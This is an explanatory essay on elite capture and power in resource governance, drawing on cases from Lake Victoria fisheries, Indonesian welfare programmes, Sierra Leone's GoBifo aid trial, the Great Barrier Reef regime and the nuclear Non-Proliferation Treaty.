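There is good evidence that Museveni ended the BMUs because he had the power to. He suspended all of them at once, without having to show which were corrupt. Nunan also suggests an electoral motive. In 2011 Museveni had won 52 percent of the vote in fishing constituencies around the lake, compared with about 69 percent nationally, so he may have wanted to punish opposition supporters or keep them from organising through the BMUs.

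The timing fits a nearly opposite motive, winning votes, at least as well. Politicians around the lake often seek votes by stopping enforcement, and suspending unpopular fisheries officers mid-campaign would have had that effect. The army's main operation began only after the election. The same thing seems to have happened on Lake Albert in November 2025. *Soldiers ordered to ease operations on L. Albert* (The Cooperator, 2025) reports that a commander told soldiers to ease off and fishers promised to support Museveni. Small-scale fishers apparently have some bargaining power when politicians need their votes, and much less after the election.

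Corruption had also weakened the system badly by 2015. Bribery was widespread, illegal hooks far outnumbered legal ones, and Nile perch catches had fallen for a decade. Museveni's suspension of the government's own fisheries officers is easier to explain as a response to corruption than as an attack on local self-government alone. But central officials had helped cause the decline by severely underfunding the BMUs and sending out an armed unit that demanded bribes. A government concerned mainly with elite capture could have kept the honest BMUs, held new elections elsewhere and ended the suspension after three months. Uganda's government instead drafted rules that gave boat owners a majority, and relied on soldiers who drew similar complaints.

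Corruption therefore helps to explain why the BMUs were vulnerable, but the state's power better explains what replaced them. Part of the local elite also helped the state. Mpomwenda and colleagues identify an association dominated by commercial Nile perch fishers as a major force behind the suspension. Its members gave the army boats, engines and information, and the association appointed two people at every major landing site to report illegal fishing. These boat owners had to share seats on BMU committees with crew and traders, whereas allying with the army got them strict enforcement of rules that suited their larger boats. Fishers with small paddled boats, who sold mostly to local and regional markets, had much less to offer the state.

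## Measured capture in Indonesia and Sierra Leone, and whether central control does better

Uganda's president suspended the committees on Lake Victoria, citing corruption, but nobody had measured how much committee leaders took or whether soldiers would take less. Most case studies of capture lack similar measurements. To estimate how large capture usually is, researchers need a basis for comparison and many villages chosen without regard to how much capture occurs there. Economists have come closest to this in studies of welfare programmes in Indonesia and aid grants in Sierra Leone.

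### Who gets welfare in Indonesia

For *Does Elite Capture Matter?* (2019), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues surveyed 3,998 households in 400 villages across three Indonesian provinces. In each village they interviewed the head of one randomly chosen neighbourhood and nine households of the type a new cash programme was meant for. They classed a household as elite if at least two respondents named it as a leader's household or said it was related to a leader by blood or marriage. Formal leaders held government posts, while informal leaders included teachers and religious figures.

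The survey covered three existing programmes. The table shows how much more likely elite households were to receive each one than other households with the same consumption per person, a common measure of household living standards.

| Programme | Share of households that received it | Formal leaders and their relatives | Informal leaders and their relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments, 2008 | 38.7 percent | 4.7 points likelier | 6.6 points less likely |
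| Health insurance for the poor | 42.5 percent | 8.2 points likelier | 6.4 points less likely |
| Subsidised rice | 75.1 percent | 3.2 points likelier | 6.1 points less likely |

Formal leaders captured some of the benefits, and informal leaders received less than their neighbours. Alatas and colleagues note that people who enter government service may differ from those who become leaders through community work. Opportunity may also matter, since formal leaders had their largest advantage in health insurance, where local leaders could in practice add people at their own discretion. A survey that grouped all leaders together might have missed the capture, because the informal leaders' lower benefits partly offset the formal leaders' higher ones.

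Formal leaders and their relatives made up about 15 percent of the population. If they had a 50 percent chance of getting health insurance and everyone else had a 42 percent chance, they would make up about 17 percent of the people insured, which is capture on a small scale.

The harm to the poor also depends on how much richer the favoured households are. In these villages, formal leaders and their relatives consumed only 9 percent more than non-elite households. Multiplying their share of the population, their relative advantage and this difference in consumption gives

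0.15 × (0.08 ÷ 0.42) × 0.09 ≈ 0.003.

Because of capture, health insurance went to people who were on average about 0.3 percent better off than those who would otherwise have received it, so the programme was slightly less well targeted at the poor.

Alatas and colleagues then made a fuller calculation that gave extra money more weight the poorer the household. They set the gain from giving every benefit to the poorest households at 100 percent. The health insurance programme achieved 61.8 percent of that gain, and would have achieved 62.9 percent without capture by formal leaders. Across the three existing programmes and the new one, ending this capture would have added about half a percentage point on average.

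Better administration would have added far more than eliminating capture. Indonesian officials cannot reliably observe a household's consumption, so they estimate it from possessions and other characteristics. Alatas and colleagues calculated that applying the official formula to every household, with accurate data, would have added between 7 and 17 percentage points, depending on the programme. They conclude that the consequences of capture are "simply not bad enough to give up everything else to prevent it", and that training local leaders may help the poor more than excluding those leaders would.

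This conclusion depends heavily on the 9 percent. If formal leaders had consumed twice as much as their neighbours, the same favouritism would have produced a figure of about 3 percent instead of 0.3 percent. The calculation also counts no welfare loss when a village head gives his poor cousin the place of an equally poor stranger, although the stranger would have good reason to object. The survey recorded who received a benefit, so it would miss a leader who took a cut of the money, as the two village heads in Lucas's Sumatran study did.

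The new cash programme let the researchers compare central and local selection. In a randomly chosen half of the 400 villages, central officials selected the recipients with their formula. In the other half, residents ranked households by poverty at a meeting, and the government accepted the ranking without further checks. In half of the meeting villages, the researchers asked the neighbourhood head to invite only five to eight local leaders, and in the rest they invited everyone.

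Neither method produced capture. At a given level of consumption, formal leaders and their relatives were 3.4 percentage points less likely than others to receive the cash under central selection, and 4.2 points less likely under local selection. This difference could easily be due to chance. Meetings attended only by leaders did not favour leaders' families either.

This is good evidence that central selection did no better at preventing capture in this programme, but the programme was easy to protect. Only about 12 percent of households received it, and as Alatas and colleagues point out, a leader's family can plausibly pass for middle-income but not for one of the poorest in the village. Leaders may also have behaved better than usual at meetings that outsiders had arranged. And village leaders had some influence over central selection, because they suggested some of the households for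 officials to assess.

### New committees under old chiefs in Sierra Leone

The Indonesian study measured who received benefits, while researchers in Sierra Leone also tested whether an aid programme could change who made decisions. Sierra Leone's 149 paramount chiefs come from hereditary ruling houses and serve for life. They have considerable control over land, labour and local courts, and in much of the country women cannot become chiefs. Many scholars think anger at the chiefs and at a corrupt central government contributed to the civil war of 1991 to 2002.

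After Sierra Leone's civil war, the government and the World Bank set up GoBifo ("move forward" in Krio), a community-driven development programme, in which donors give money to a community that then chooses and runs its own projects. In *Reshaping Institutions* (2012), Casey, Glennerster and Miguel compared 118 villages that received the programme with 118 that did not. A computer had assigned the villages at random, so later differences between the groups are probably due to the programme.

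Each village in the programme received $4,667, or roughly $100 per household, at a time when the average income was not much more than that per person per year. Villagers formed a development committee to plan projects such as latrines, school repairs and communal farms. The programme had several rules and practices to include women and "youths", meaning adults under 35:

- One of the three people who signed for the village bank account had to be a woman.
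- Villages had to show that they were including these groups before they received the next instalment.
- Staff encouraged women and youths to manage projects of their own.
- Staff recorded how many women and youths came to meetings and spoke.

The staff lived in the area and spent about a day a week in each village. The programme spent about as much on training, organising and oversight as it did on grants.

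The material results were good. By 2009, 46 percent of comparison villages had a working latrine, and the share was 21 percentage points higher in programme villages. Programme villages also had about 30 percent more small traders, and their households owned more. When the researchers checked 273 payments in the programme's accounts, villagers confirmed 86.5 percent of them. The programme held signed vouchers for the rest, so little money seems to have gone missing.

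Casey and colleagues then tested whether decisions had become more inclusive. They offered each village a choice between a carton of batteries and bags of salt, and watched the villagers discuss it. On average, about 25 women attended the meeting and only two spoke. Women in the programme villages were no more likely to speak than women elsewhere, even after almost four years of encouragement. Villages also received vouchers for building materials, which they could redeem only if they raised matching funds. Among programme villages, 52 percent used the vouchers, compared with 54 percent of the other villages, so the new committees had apparently not made it easier to organise.

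The old elite largely ran the new committees. About half of the comparison villages had a committee of their own, and in both groups of villages about 88 percent of committee chairs were men, 87 percent were over 35, and 52 percent were traditional authorities or elders. Women gained in one office, serving as treasurers on 57 percent of the programme's committees, against 31 percent of those in the comparison villages.

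To look for capture of benefits, the researchers gave every village a large plastic tarpaulin, which people in Sierra Leone use to dry grain or patch a leaking roof. They came back unannounced five months later. Of the villages that had used the tarpaulin, 86 percent had put it to a public use, such as drying rice. It had ended up on one person's roof in fewer than 3 percent of villages. The programme had no effect on capture, because there was so little to begin with.

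The tarpaulin is a mild test of elite capture because the researchers handed it over at an open meeting, where everyone could see that it belonged to the village. Casey and colleagues accept that a chief who received one quietly might have kept it. Still, most villages stored the tarpaulin at the chief's house, so he could have taken it later. The result agrees with the earlier Indonesian evidence that elites can control a project without taking its benefits.

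The study also shows how easily a researcher can find capture, or its absence, by choosing which outcomes to report. People in programme villages were 11 percentage points less likely to say that everyone had an equal say over the tarpaulin, which, on its own, would suggest that the programme strengthened the elite. But they were also 6 points more likely to say that someone other than a chiefdom official had the most influence over it, which would suggest the opposite. Casey and colleagues had 334 outcomes, but they had committed in advance to how they would group and analyse them.

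Four years may be too short to change village politics. In *Long-Run Effects of Aid*, Casey, Glennerster and colleagues (2023) returned to all 236 villages in 2016, eleven years after the programme began. The effect on infrastructure and economic activity was 0.20 standard deviations, about two-thirds of its 2009 size. The effect on village institutions was 0.07 standard deviations, enough on a typical measure to move a village from the middle of the ranking to about the 53rd percentile. The institutional gains were in collective action, trust and membership of local groups. The programme had no clear effect on the inclusion of women and youths or on the power of local authorities.

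The follow-up is harder to interpret than the original trial because about half of the programme villages had since received further grants, which were not assigned at random. The researchers could also afford to survey only communities in 2016, not households. The original finding is in some dispute too, since Anderson and Magruder reanalysed the 2009 data with a more sensitive method and found some positive effects on institutions. Even so, the effects were much smaller than the effect on institutions of about 0.25 that policymakers in Sierra Leone had predicted before anyone analysed the 2016 data.

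Reserved posts have achieved more in India, where studies found that quotas for women and disadvantaged castes in local government shifted public spending towards what those groups wanted. Casey and colleagues suggest that the Indian quotas did more because they gave marginalised people authority over large sums within a formal state body, whereas GoBifo encouraged villages to include them without challenging the chiefs.

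### Why aid is an easier case than a commons

Capture probably looks smaller in welfare lists and aid grants than it would in a commons. Preserving a forest or a fishery, unlike handing out tarpaulins, requires people to hold back, and elites can shift that burden onto others, as they did when forest committees banned firewood collection. In both countries, outsiders also supplied the money, set many of the rules and could check how the money was used. In Sierra Leone, they could withhold the next instalment. A village that owns or manages a resource itself may have no such outside oversight.

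The amounts at stake were also modest. In the Nepalese forest group that sold discounted timber, the discount was worth almost two-thirds of the net benefit. This is not directly comparable with Indonesia's half a percentage point, because the Nepalese figure is a share of money and the Indonesian figure measures lost welfare. Converting one into the other would require knowing how much richer the timber buyers were than everyone else. They were probably well over 9 percent richer, since they needed enough savings to pay in advance.

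### Local or national capture

People who distrust village elites often want a higher authority to step in, but higher authorities have elites too. American experience partly supports intervention, because the federal government had to protect minorities from state and local governments in the civil rights era. In Sierra Leone, however, President Siaka Stevens abolished elected district governments in 1972 and declared a one-party state in 1978. In those decades the country's leaders enriched themselves through illicit diamond deals while public services decayed.

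Bardhan and Mookherjee, in *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (2000), built a model to work out when capture is worse in local government and when it is worse in national government. Two parties compete for votes in a society of poor, middle-income and rich people. Informed voters choose largely by what each party's policy would do for them, while uninformed voters respond to campaign spending. Richer people are more likely to be informed, and only the rich have a lobby, which gives money to parties in return for favourable policies.

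A party that wants to win therefore has to please informed voters and raise money to sway the others. In the model, its policy gives each poor or middle-income person a weight equal to the share of that class who are informed. Each rich person's weight is

share of the rich who are informed + (share of the rich who contribute × effect of campaign money × the party's chance of winning).

Suppose that 40 percent of the poor and 80 percent of the rich are informed, half of the rich contribute, the effect of money is 1, and the party has a 50 percent chance of winning. Each poor person then has a weight of 0.4 and each rich person 0.8 + (0.5 × 1 × 0.5) = 1.05, so the party gives a rich person about 2.6 times as much weight as a poor one. If the party's chance of winning is 90 percent, the rich person's weight rises to 1.25, because the lobby has more reason to give money to a likely winner. If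 every voter were informed, money would have no effect and everyone would have a weight of 1.

Capture is therefore worse where voters know less, the poor know much less than the rich, the rich organise well, or one party is sure to win. Under majority voting, capture would be equal at the local and national levels if these conditions were the same at both levels and all districts were alike. The table shows how capture changes when conditions differ.

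| Condition | Where capture is worse | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| National politics gets more media attention | Locally | More local voters are uninformed, so money sways more of them |
| The rich find it easier to organise in a small area | Locally | More of them contribute to the lobby |
| Districts are strongholds of opposing parties that are evenly matched nationally | Locally | The lobby can predict the local winner |
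| Districts are alike and favour the same party, but local opinion swings unpredictably | Nationally | Local swings average out across the country, so the favoured party is safer |
| Some districts are much more unequal than others | Locally in the most unequal districts, nationally compared with the most equal ones | National parties aim their money at unequal districts, but one policy applies everywhere |
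| Parties have to share power in a national coalition | Locally, in most districts | The coalition's policy is a compromise |

Several of these conditions can hold at once and have opposite effects, so Bardhan and Mookherjee conclude that only evidence from a particular country can settle the question. The row on inequality is the most relevant to commons. Decentralisation does the most harm in very unequal places, where the poor most need protection, and can reduce capture in more equal ones. Giving every village the same powers is therefore likely to have mixed results.

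The model leaves out some of the ways elites hold power. In the model, the rich buy influence over politicians and the poor vote freely. In practice, many village elites hold office themselves, and a tenant may fear his landlord when he votes. Both levels of government also always exist in the model, so it cannot describe the suspension of the local bodies on Lake Victoria.

The available comparisons do not show that central control is generally safer from elite capture. Bardhan and Mookherjee cite research by Galasso and Ravallion on a schooling programme in Bangladesh, which reached its intended recipients poorly, but less poorly at the local level. In Indonesia, central and local selection were equally good at excluding leaders' families. On Pakistan's state-run canals, influential farmers upstream got more water.

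### Outside organisations as a check

Outsiders can also help limit capture while leaving decisions with the village. Persha and Andersson (2014), in *Elite Capture Risk and Mitigation in Decentralized Forest Governance Regimes*, tested this with data on 56 forests and 174 community groups in four countries from before and after governments decentralised control. They looked at how unequally households within a community shared the forest's harvest.

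Communities made more of their own rules after decentralisation, and the risk that elites would capture the harvest rose significantly. The risk also grew with time. This evidence supports the critics of self-government more strongly than the village cases do, because it covers many sites and measures who received the benefits. But the risk was substantially lower where an outside organisation had helped to set up the forest group. Persha and Andersson think such links can make local leaders accountable, for instance because villagers can complain to somebody outside the committee.

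But outside organisations do not choose villages at random. They may prefer places where leaders are already welcoming and inclined to share, in which case those villages would have had less capture anyway. Agarwal's similar finding on women's attendance in Gujarat has the same weakness.

The Sierra Leonean trial avoids this problem, and its results are less encouraging about outside help. Organisers visited for years and spent as much on training and oversight as on grants, yet elders and chiefs kept control of the committees. The two findings may be compatible, since Persha and Andersson measured who received the harvest, and an outside organisation might make leaders share more fairly without replacing them. In Sierra Leone, hardly anyone captured the tarpaulin even in villages without the programme, so the trial could not show whether outsiders reduce capture where it is common.

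Outside help also tends to fade. In 2009 the programme villages were 40 percentage points more likely than the others to have a development committee, but by 2016 the gap had shrunk to 17 points. Local opponents of the elite can keep up the pressure for longer. *Elite Capture and Forest Governance in India*, a dissertation that combines case studies of three local governments with a larger dataset, concludes that capture declines when the state or another outsider deliberately favours the poor, and when independent local people or groups constantly challenge the elite's authority.

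## Industry influence in the regime for the Great Barrier Reef

The Great Barrier Reef is a useful contrast to the poor villages of Indonesia and Sierra Leone because Australia is rich, has many scientists and lets people criticise the government. If powerful interests can shape the rules to their advantage there too, poverty and weak institutions do not fully explain capture. The reef region is about the size of Italy or Japan, according to Tiffany Morrison, who led social science research at Australia's centre for coral reef studies. Fishing crews share its fish, while farms, ports and builders along the coast share the water's limited capacity to absorb their runoff.

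The Australian government manages the marine park, mainly through the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority, which has its own legal powers. The government has worked closely with the state of Queensland since 1979. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has provided international oversight since the reef became a World Heritage site in 1981. UNESCO cannot give Australia orders, but a site can be listed as World Heritage "in danger", which signals to other countries that its government needs to act. Resource companies and coastal developers have no formal authority over the reef, but they lobby the governments that issue the permits they need.

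By 2011 the governance regime for the Great Barrier Reef had an excellent reputation. A 2004 rezoning, which divided the reef into eight zones for different activities, had won 19 awards. But in 2014 UNESCO was considering adding the reef to its List of World Heritage in Danger.

### More plans and less protection

Many studies of polycentric governance would have missed what happened in between. Baldwin reviewed 179 empirical articles and found that most covered two years or less. A researcher who visited the reef only in 2010 and 2011 would probably have judged the regime a success.

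*Evolving polycentric governance of the Great Barrier Reef* (Morrison, 2017) follows the regime from 1975. Morrison examined its structure, context and effectiveness separately, using in-depth interviews, organisational records, participant observation and data on population, the economy and employment. Between 1975 and 2011, the regime developed into a robust set of arrangements to deal with threats from the sea, the land and the wider world. But she identified at least ten types of change from 2005 onwards, some deliberate and others due to changing circumstances. The dense structure of bodies and agreements remained stable while the regime's effectiveness changed.

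*The Great Barrier Reef's safety net is becoming more complex but less effective* (Morrison, 2017), an article for general readers, describes how successive governments announced new laws, programmes, funds and plans while cutting back existing ones. Queensland dropped its laws on coasts and river catchments in 2013, and the national government dropped its climate law and policy in 2014. Funding for the agencies responsible for the reef did not keep up with their costs, even as a boom in mining and population gave them more work. The marine park authority also lost some of its independence in small steps.

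Counting institutions would not reveal this decline. Suppose a government repeals one binding law on coastal building and announces two funds and a plan. The regime has two more instruments, but builders face fewer limits. The extra instruments also give people who care about the reef more to keep track of. Morrison writes that they increasingly had to concentrate on how the parts fitted together rather than on making them effective.

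Morrison, Adger and colleagues (2019), in *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance*, accept that many centres can back each other up, but argue that they can also allow manipulation and hide it. If five bodies share responsibility for water quality, each can blame the others when it gets worse. A company with a large legal staff can follow all five, while a small conservation group may be able to follow only one. Baldwin notes that actors with enough money and skill can also create new rules or forums that serve their own interests.

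Such manipulation can help a regime to fail even if nobody abolishes it. Morrison and colleagues call one form of failure drift, in which a regime does not adapt to a major change in its circumstances. Zoning can keep fishing boats out of part of the reef but cannot stop the sea from warming, so a regime that relied on zoning would gradually protect the reef less as the climate warmed, even if everyone obeyed the zones. The government's Reef 2050 Plan of 2015 contained very little about human-caused climate change, which suggests that drift was a real danger.

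The other form is conversion, in which the bodies survive but new goals replace their original ones. Morrison's study found deliberate changes that threatened conversion, but did not claim that it had taken place. One policy that could have this effect, dating from 2012, requires developers who want to build on or near the reef to pay into the Reef Trust, which funds work on water quality. According to Morrison, the policy has also made it easier to get consent to build.

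The national environment department approves the developments and also oversees the fund that the developers pay into. The fund receives a developer's payment only if the department lets the project go ahead. Morrison found no evidence of corruption, but she found no mechanism to limit undue influence from industry, and she thinks most people would see a conflict of interest. The money may well pay for useful work, and some projects would have gone ahead without the policy. But as with the discounted timber in Nepal, better-off actors can gain from the arrangement without anyone breaking a rule.

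### Three types of power

Researchers can easily overlook this kind of influence if they study only formal authority. *Mitigation and adaptation in polycentric systems* (Morrison, Adger and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposed the three types of power that Mudliar later applied to Lake Victoria. This typology is meant for whole systems with many centres, whereas Whaley's framework adds power to Ostrom's guide for studying local situations. The reef examples in the table come from the 2019 article.

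| Type | What it consists of | Example on the reef | How researchers can study it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power by design | Formal authority to make rules, raise taxes and allocate money | The national government sets rules for conservation and use through legislation and the marine park authority, in agreement with Queensland | Laws, budgets and staff numbers |
| Pragmatic power | Discretion in interpreting, applying and monitoring rules | Officials aligned with industry avoid applying rules on new and continuing threats | Interviews, surveys and long periods of observation |
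| Framing power | The ability to shape what people see as the problem | Industry groups, politicians and parts of the media say that reef rules, scientists and campaigners are holding back the economy | Analysis of texts, professional backgrounds and changes in policy ideas |

Industry groups and their allies on the Great Barrier Reef had no formal authority to repeal laws. According to Morrison and colleagues, however, their message created public support for repealing laws on coastal development, land clearing and renewable energy. Governments that did have the authority could then repeal such laws with less political risk. Officials could also weaken a law that remained in force by not applying it.

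Discretion is the hardest of the three to prove. An agency may leave a rule unenforced because it favours industry or because it has too few inspectors, and the reef agencies were short of money. Comparing the enforcement of rules that cost industry a lot with that of rules that cost it little could help separate the two explanations. A staff shortage should weaken enforcement of both, while favouritism should mainly weaken enforcement of the expensive ones. The condition of the coral is a poor test of industry influence, because even an independent marine park authority could not have prevented the mass bleaching of 2016, which resulted from global warming.

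Discretion can also have good and bad effects at the same time. In Brazil, the committees that manage river basins allow a member to represent any one sector, such as farming or industry, for only two years, to stop anyone from accumulating power. Well-connected members get around the limit by arranging to represent a different sector each time their term ends. They keep other people out, but they also remember what earlier committees decided and why, which makes the committees' work more consistent.

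Framing power does not always favour business. In Brazil's dry north-east, technical experts used their control of climate forecasts to promote a cautious policy that benefited ecosystems and to limit the influence of economically and politically powerful committee members. In the wetter south-east, hydropower companies dominated decisions at the expense of other water users. The experts in the north-east may have made better decisions, but critical institutionalists would object to the exclusion of committee members from those decisions, even where the river benefits.

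*Institutional navigation for polycentric sustainability governance* (Lubell and Morrison, 2021) compares the reef with San Francisco Bay, which also has many overlapping bodies. People in the bay used this complexity to increase collective welfare and the ability to adapt, while people on the reef used it to protect their own interests. With only two cases, it is hard to tell which of the many differences between California and Queensland mattered most. But the comparison shows that a complex system does not have to serve whoever understands it best, so having many centres is not enough to explain the reef's problems.

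Creating more forums has mixed effects too. In *Building blocks of polycentric governance* (2023), Morrison and Bodin broke the reef regime down into small recurring patterns of links between actors and the forums where they meet, and measured how these patterns changed over time. New forums can allow more people to take part and each forum to specialise in an issue. They can also fragment the system's capacity to resolve conflicts and adapt to new problems. A group that demands its own forum may therefore gain a voice in one that cannot settle the dispute that matters to it.

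Elites captured benefits more directly in REDD+ (Reducing Emissions from Deforestation and Forest Degradation), a scheme that gives developing countries incentives to preserve their forests. It therefore matters a great deal who holds the rights to the carbon in the trees. Morrison and colleagues cite research showing that national governments, local elites and foreign "carbon entrepreneurs" bypassed safeguards for indigenous communities and exploited insecure land rights to capture carbon rights and benefits. In Indonesia, powerful organisations gained influence by controlling the exchange of information between levels of government, which most others lacked the resources to do. International bodies in Washington, Geneva and London also helped set the agenda. But some local organisations used the scheme's design to make indigenous groups' land rights more secure.

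### The case for a stronger centre

Morrison and colleagues argue that research on power in environmental governance pays too much attention to the harm powerful actors do and too little to how they can steer a system well. They do not conclude that power should be spread as thinly as possible. They cite Benjamin Sovacool's study of successful polycentric approaches to energy and climate in Denmark, Brazil, Bangladesh and China, in which a key element was a central state willing to tax, regulate and invest.

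Australia's Murray–Darling Basin is another example. Several states share its rivers, and irrigation there had long exceeded sustainable limits. The national government imposed a new national law, using its power to enforce treaties, in this case an international convention on wetlands. This allowed it to override political manoeuvring by the states and other interests. The states also depended on national money, which made resistance harder. Decision-making became more centralised to make the basin more resilient to climate change.

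In 2019 Morrison and colleagues suggested that highly decentralised forms of polycentric governance may suit familiar problems where people broadly agree on the solution and have fairly equal power. Their example is water pollution from a known source, such as a factory pipe. They suggested that more centralised forms may suit new problems like climate change, where people disagree about solutions and power is very unequal.

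The suggestion makes sense for weaker parties. People with similar power can hold each other to a bargain, as neighbouring farmers often do. If one party is much stronger, the others may need a body that can make it comply. But Morrison and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis for future research, and the reef is an awkward case for it. The national government dismantled its own climate law, and national officials ran the offset policy. Giving them more authority would have helped only if industry had less influence over them than over the bodies that lost that authority. Uganda's president also had ample central power on Lake Victoria, and small-scale fishers there lost thousands of boats.

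The 2017 article also raises the possibility of giving the weakest actors a veto. This would give them some of the bargaining power that downstream farmers have when a canal depends on their labour, even if the strong do not otherwise need them. A herders' association in Usangu with a veto could have refused the distant grazing area until the village council offered a better one. However, Baldwin's review lists too many veto points among the dangers of polycentric systems, because a few holdouts can block a response that everyone else needs. A veto also protects existing arrangements, so it helps weak actors who want to stop something much more than those who need a new rule.

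### Syndromes and remedies

Michael McGinnis, Elizabeth Baldwin and Andreas Thiel use the word "syndromes" for patterns of bad governance that can trap a polycentric system. The Ostrom Workshop's *Understanding undesirable trajectories of collective action* summarises several. Gross inequalities of power can become part of the institutions, and private actors can misuse public authority to promote their own interests. Authoritarian or technocratic rule can emerge. Powerful actors can also hide their intentions behind administrative burdens, which make an already complicated system harder to follow.

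The soldiers on Lake Victoria resemble the authoritarian form, and the experts in north-eastern Brazil resemble the technocratic one. The reef most closely matches the form in which private interests influence public authority, although the evidence is more of influence than of outright control. One problem can also lead to another, because a group that gains influence over the rules can make them more complicated, leaving fewer people able to challenge it later.

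McGinnis, Baldwin and Thiel propose that "system stewards" can use countervailing forces to move such a system back towards better governance. Morrison and colleagues draw on Archon Fung's idea of a "civic immune system" to describe what some of these forces could be. Government audit offices, private certifiers and non-profit groups such as Transparency International would monitor powerful actors and publish their findings. Several independent watchdogs are harder to silence than one. But publicity works only if somebody with enough power responds, and anyone who looked up each department's role could already see the offset policy's conflict of interest.

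Officials from all levels of government, scientists, environmental groups and industry representatives proposed more specific reforms for the reef at a workshop. Morrison reports that their first recommendation was that Australia meet its Paris climate commitments. They also wanted stronger independent oversight, for instance by bringing back a formal joint council of ministers, and proper funding for the reef's protection. They recommended changing the marine park authority's board and senior management to restore its independence and diversity. Most of these remedies depend on the governments that had weakened the earlier safeguards, so reformers needed a way to pressure them.

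UNESCO has provided some of that pressure. After it considered the reef for the danger list in 2014, the Australian government produced the Reef 2050 Plan, and in 2015 UNESCO decided against listing the reef until it had assessed progress. Morrison's study found that steering by international organisations, together with shocks such as the 2016 bleaching, had begun to realign the regime. But in 2016 the government also successfully lobbied UNESCO to remove the reef and other Australian sites from a report on climate change and tourism at World Heritage sites, despite protests from scientists.

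In 2017 Morrison wrote that a danger listing seemed inevitable without real reform. Nine years later, UNESCO published a draft decision that would again keep the reef off the list. Reuters' *Australia welcomes draft UNESCO decision to keep Great Barrier Reef off danger list* (2026) notes that the reef is still struggling. According to the South China Morning Post's *Australia's Great Barrier Reef avoids 'in danger' listing by Unesco* (2026), UNESCO says in the draft that Australia is working to address concerns about climate change, water quality and sustainable fishing.

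The threat of a listing may have pushed Australia to do more for the reef, in which case UNESCO's oversight worked without an actual listing. But Australia persuaded UNESCO to change a report in 2016, so it may also be able to influence a listing. Even if the government resisted its own industries completely, it could address only some of UNESCO's concerns. Australia can regulate its fisheries and the runoff from its land, but the warming that bleaches the coral comes from emissions all over the world.

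## Nuclear restraint under rules written by the strongest states

No single government can decide which countries have nuclear weapons, just as none can stop the emissions that bleach the reef's coral. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and more than 180 do not. Several separate arrangements support this restraint. The main one is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which 191 countries have joined, according to the research institute Brookings. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and exporting countries coordinate their sales through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Countries in Latin America, Africa, the South Pacific, South-East Asia and Central Asia have made their regions nuclear-weapon-free zones. Washington and Moscow also limited their arsenals for decades through bilateral deals. The system is polycentric, but the same few states have great influence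 in most of its parts.

### Two classes of members

UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* divides members into two classes, defining nuclear-weapon states as those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. India, which first tested a device in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons.

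The five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. All other members promise not to make or acquire them, and accept inspections to prove it. In return, they have a right to civilian nuclear technology. Under Article VI, every member promises to pursue "negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline and names nobody to judge whether the talks are serious. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that the duty includes bringing such negotiations to a conclusion, but its opinion was not binding.

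Inspections differ as well, as IAEA's *Safeguards agreements* explains.

| States | Nuclear weapons under the treaty | What the IAEA inspects |
|---|---|---|
| The five nuclear-weapon states | Allowed, in any number | Facilities that the state offers and the agency selects |
| All other members | Forbidden | All nuclear material in the country |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | Never joined | Only the facilities and items named in an agreement |

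By May 2023, 182 states had accepted inspection of all their nuclear material, though about 100 of them had simplified arrangements, mostly because they had little or no such material. For the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, Hiroshima for Peace lists only 11 inspected facilities from the International Atomic Energy Agency's report on 2019: three each in China, France and Britain, and one each in Russia and the United States. Much of this gap exists because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets only these five states have nuclear weapons. Inspectors check that nobody diverts civilian material into weapons, and there is less reason to check this where making weapons is legal.

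The five can also protect their position. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every country then on the IAEA's board. Any of the five can therefore always block a change, while a weaker country can do so only while it sits on the board. When the board finds that a state has broken its inspection agreement, it reports the case to the United Nations Security Council, where the same five countries have permanent seats and vetoes.

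### Does it bind the weak and spare the strong?

This charge is only partly right about the number of weapons. The world had around 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts the total at 12,187 in January 2026, a fall of more than 80 percent. The two largest nuclear powers made most of the cuts, but they did so when it suited both of them, as the Cold War ended. They still own about 83 percent of the 9,745 warheads available for use.

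The cuts in warheads may soon be reversed. All nine nuclear-armed states were modernising their arsenals in 2025, and SIPRI expects the global total to start rising. China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other state. France's president ordered an increase in the country's warheads in March 2026.

The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Russia had offered to keep the main limits, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By late September the two sides had still not begun negotiations, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*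 (2026). In November the American, Chinese and Russian leaders pledged a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

An analyst quoted in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit* (Cole, 2026) says China sees a three-way nuclear negotiation as unfair to it. A freeze at present levels would leave China with 620 warheads, against roughly 4,000 each for the United States and Russia. Countries without nuclear weapons have similarly complained since 1968 that the NPT turns the distribution of power at one moment into a rule.

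The 1995 decision to extend the NPT indefinitely gives the charge stronger support. The treaty initially ran for 25 years, after which a majority of members could extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. Fixed periods would have let the weaker states regularly demand progress on disarmament before they agreed to continue. They accepted an indefinite extension in return for regular reviews, a set of principles for judging progress, and a resolution on a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, as America's Best History recounts. A treaty banning all nuclear tests followed in 1996 but has never entered into force, and the Middle Eastern zone has not been established.

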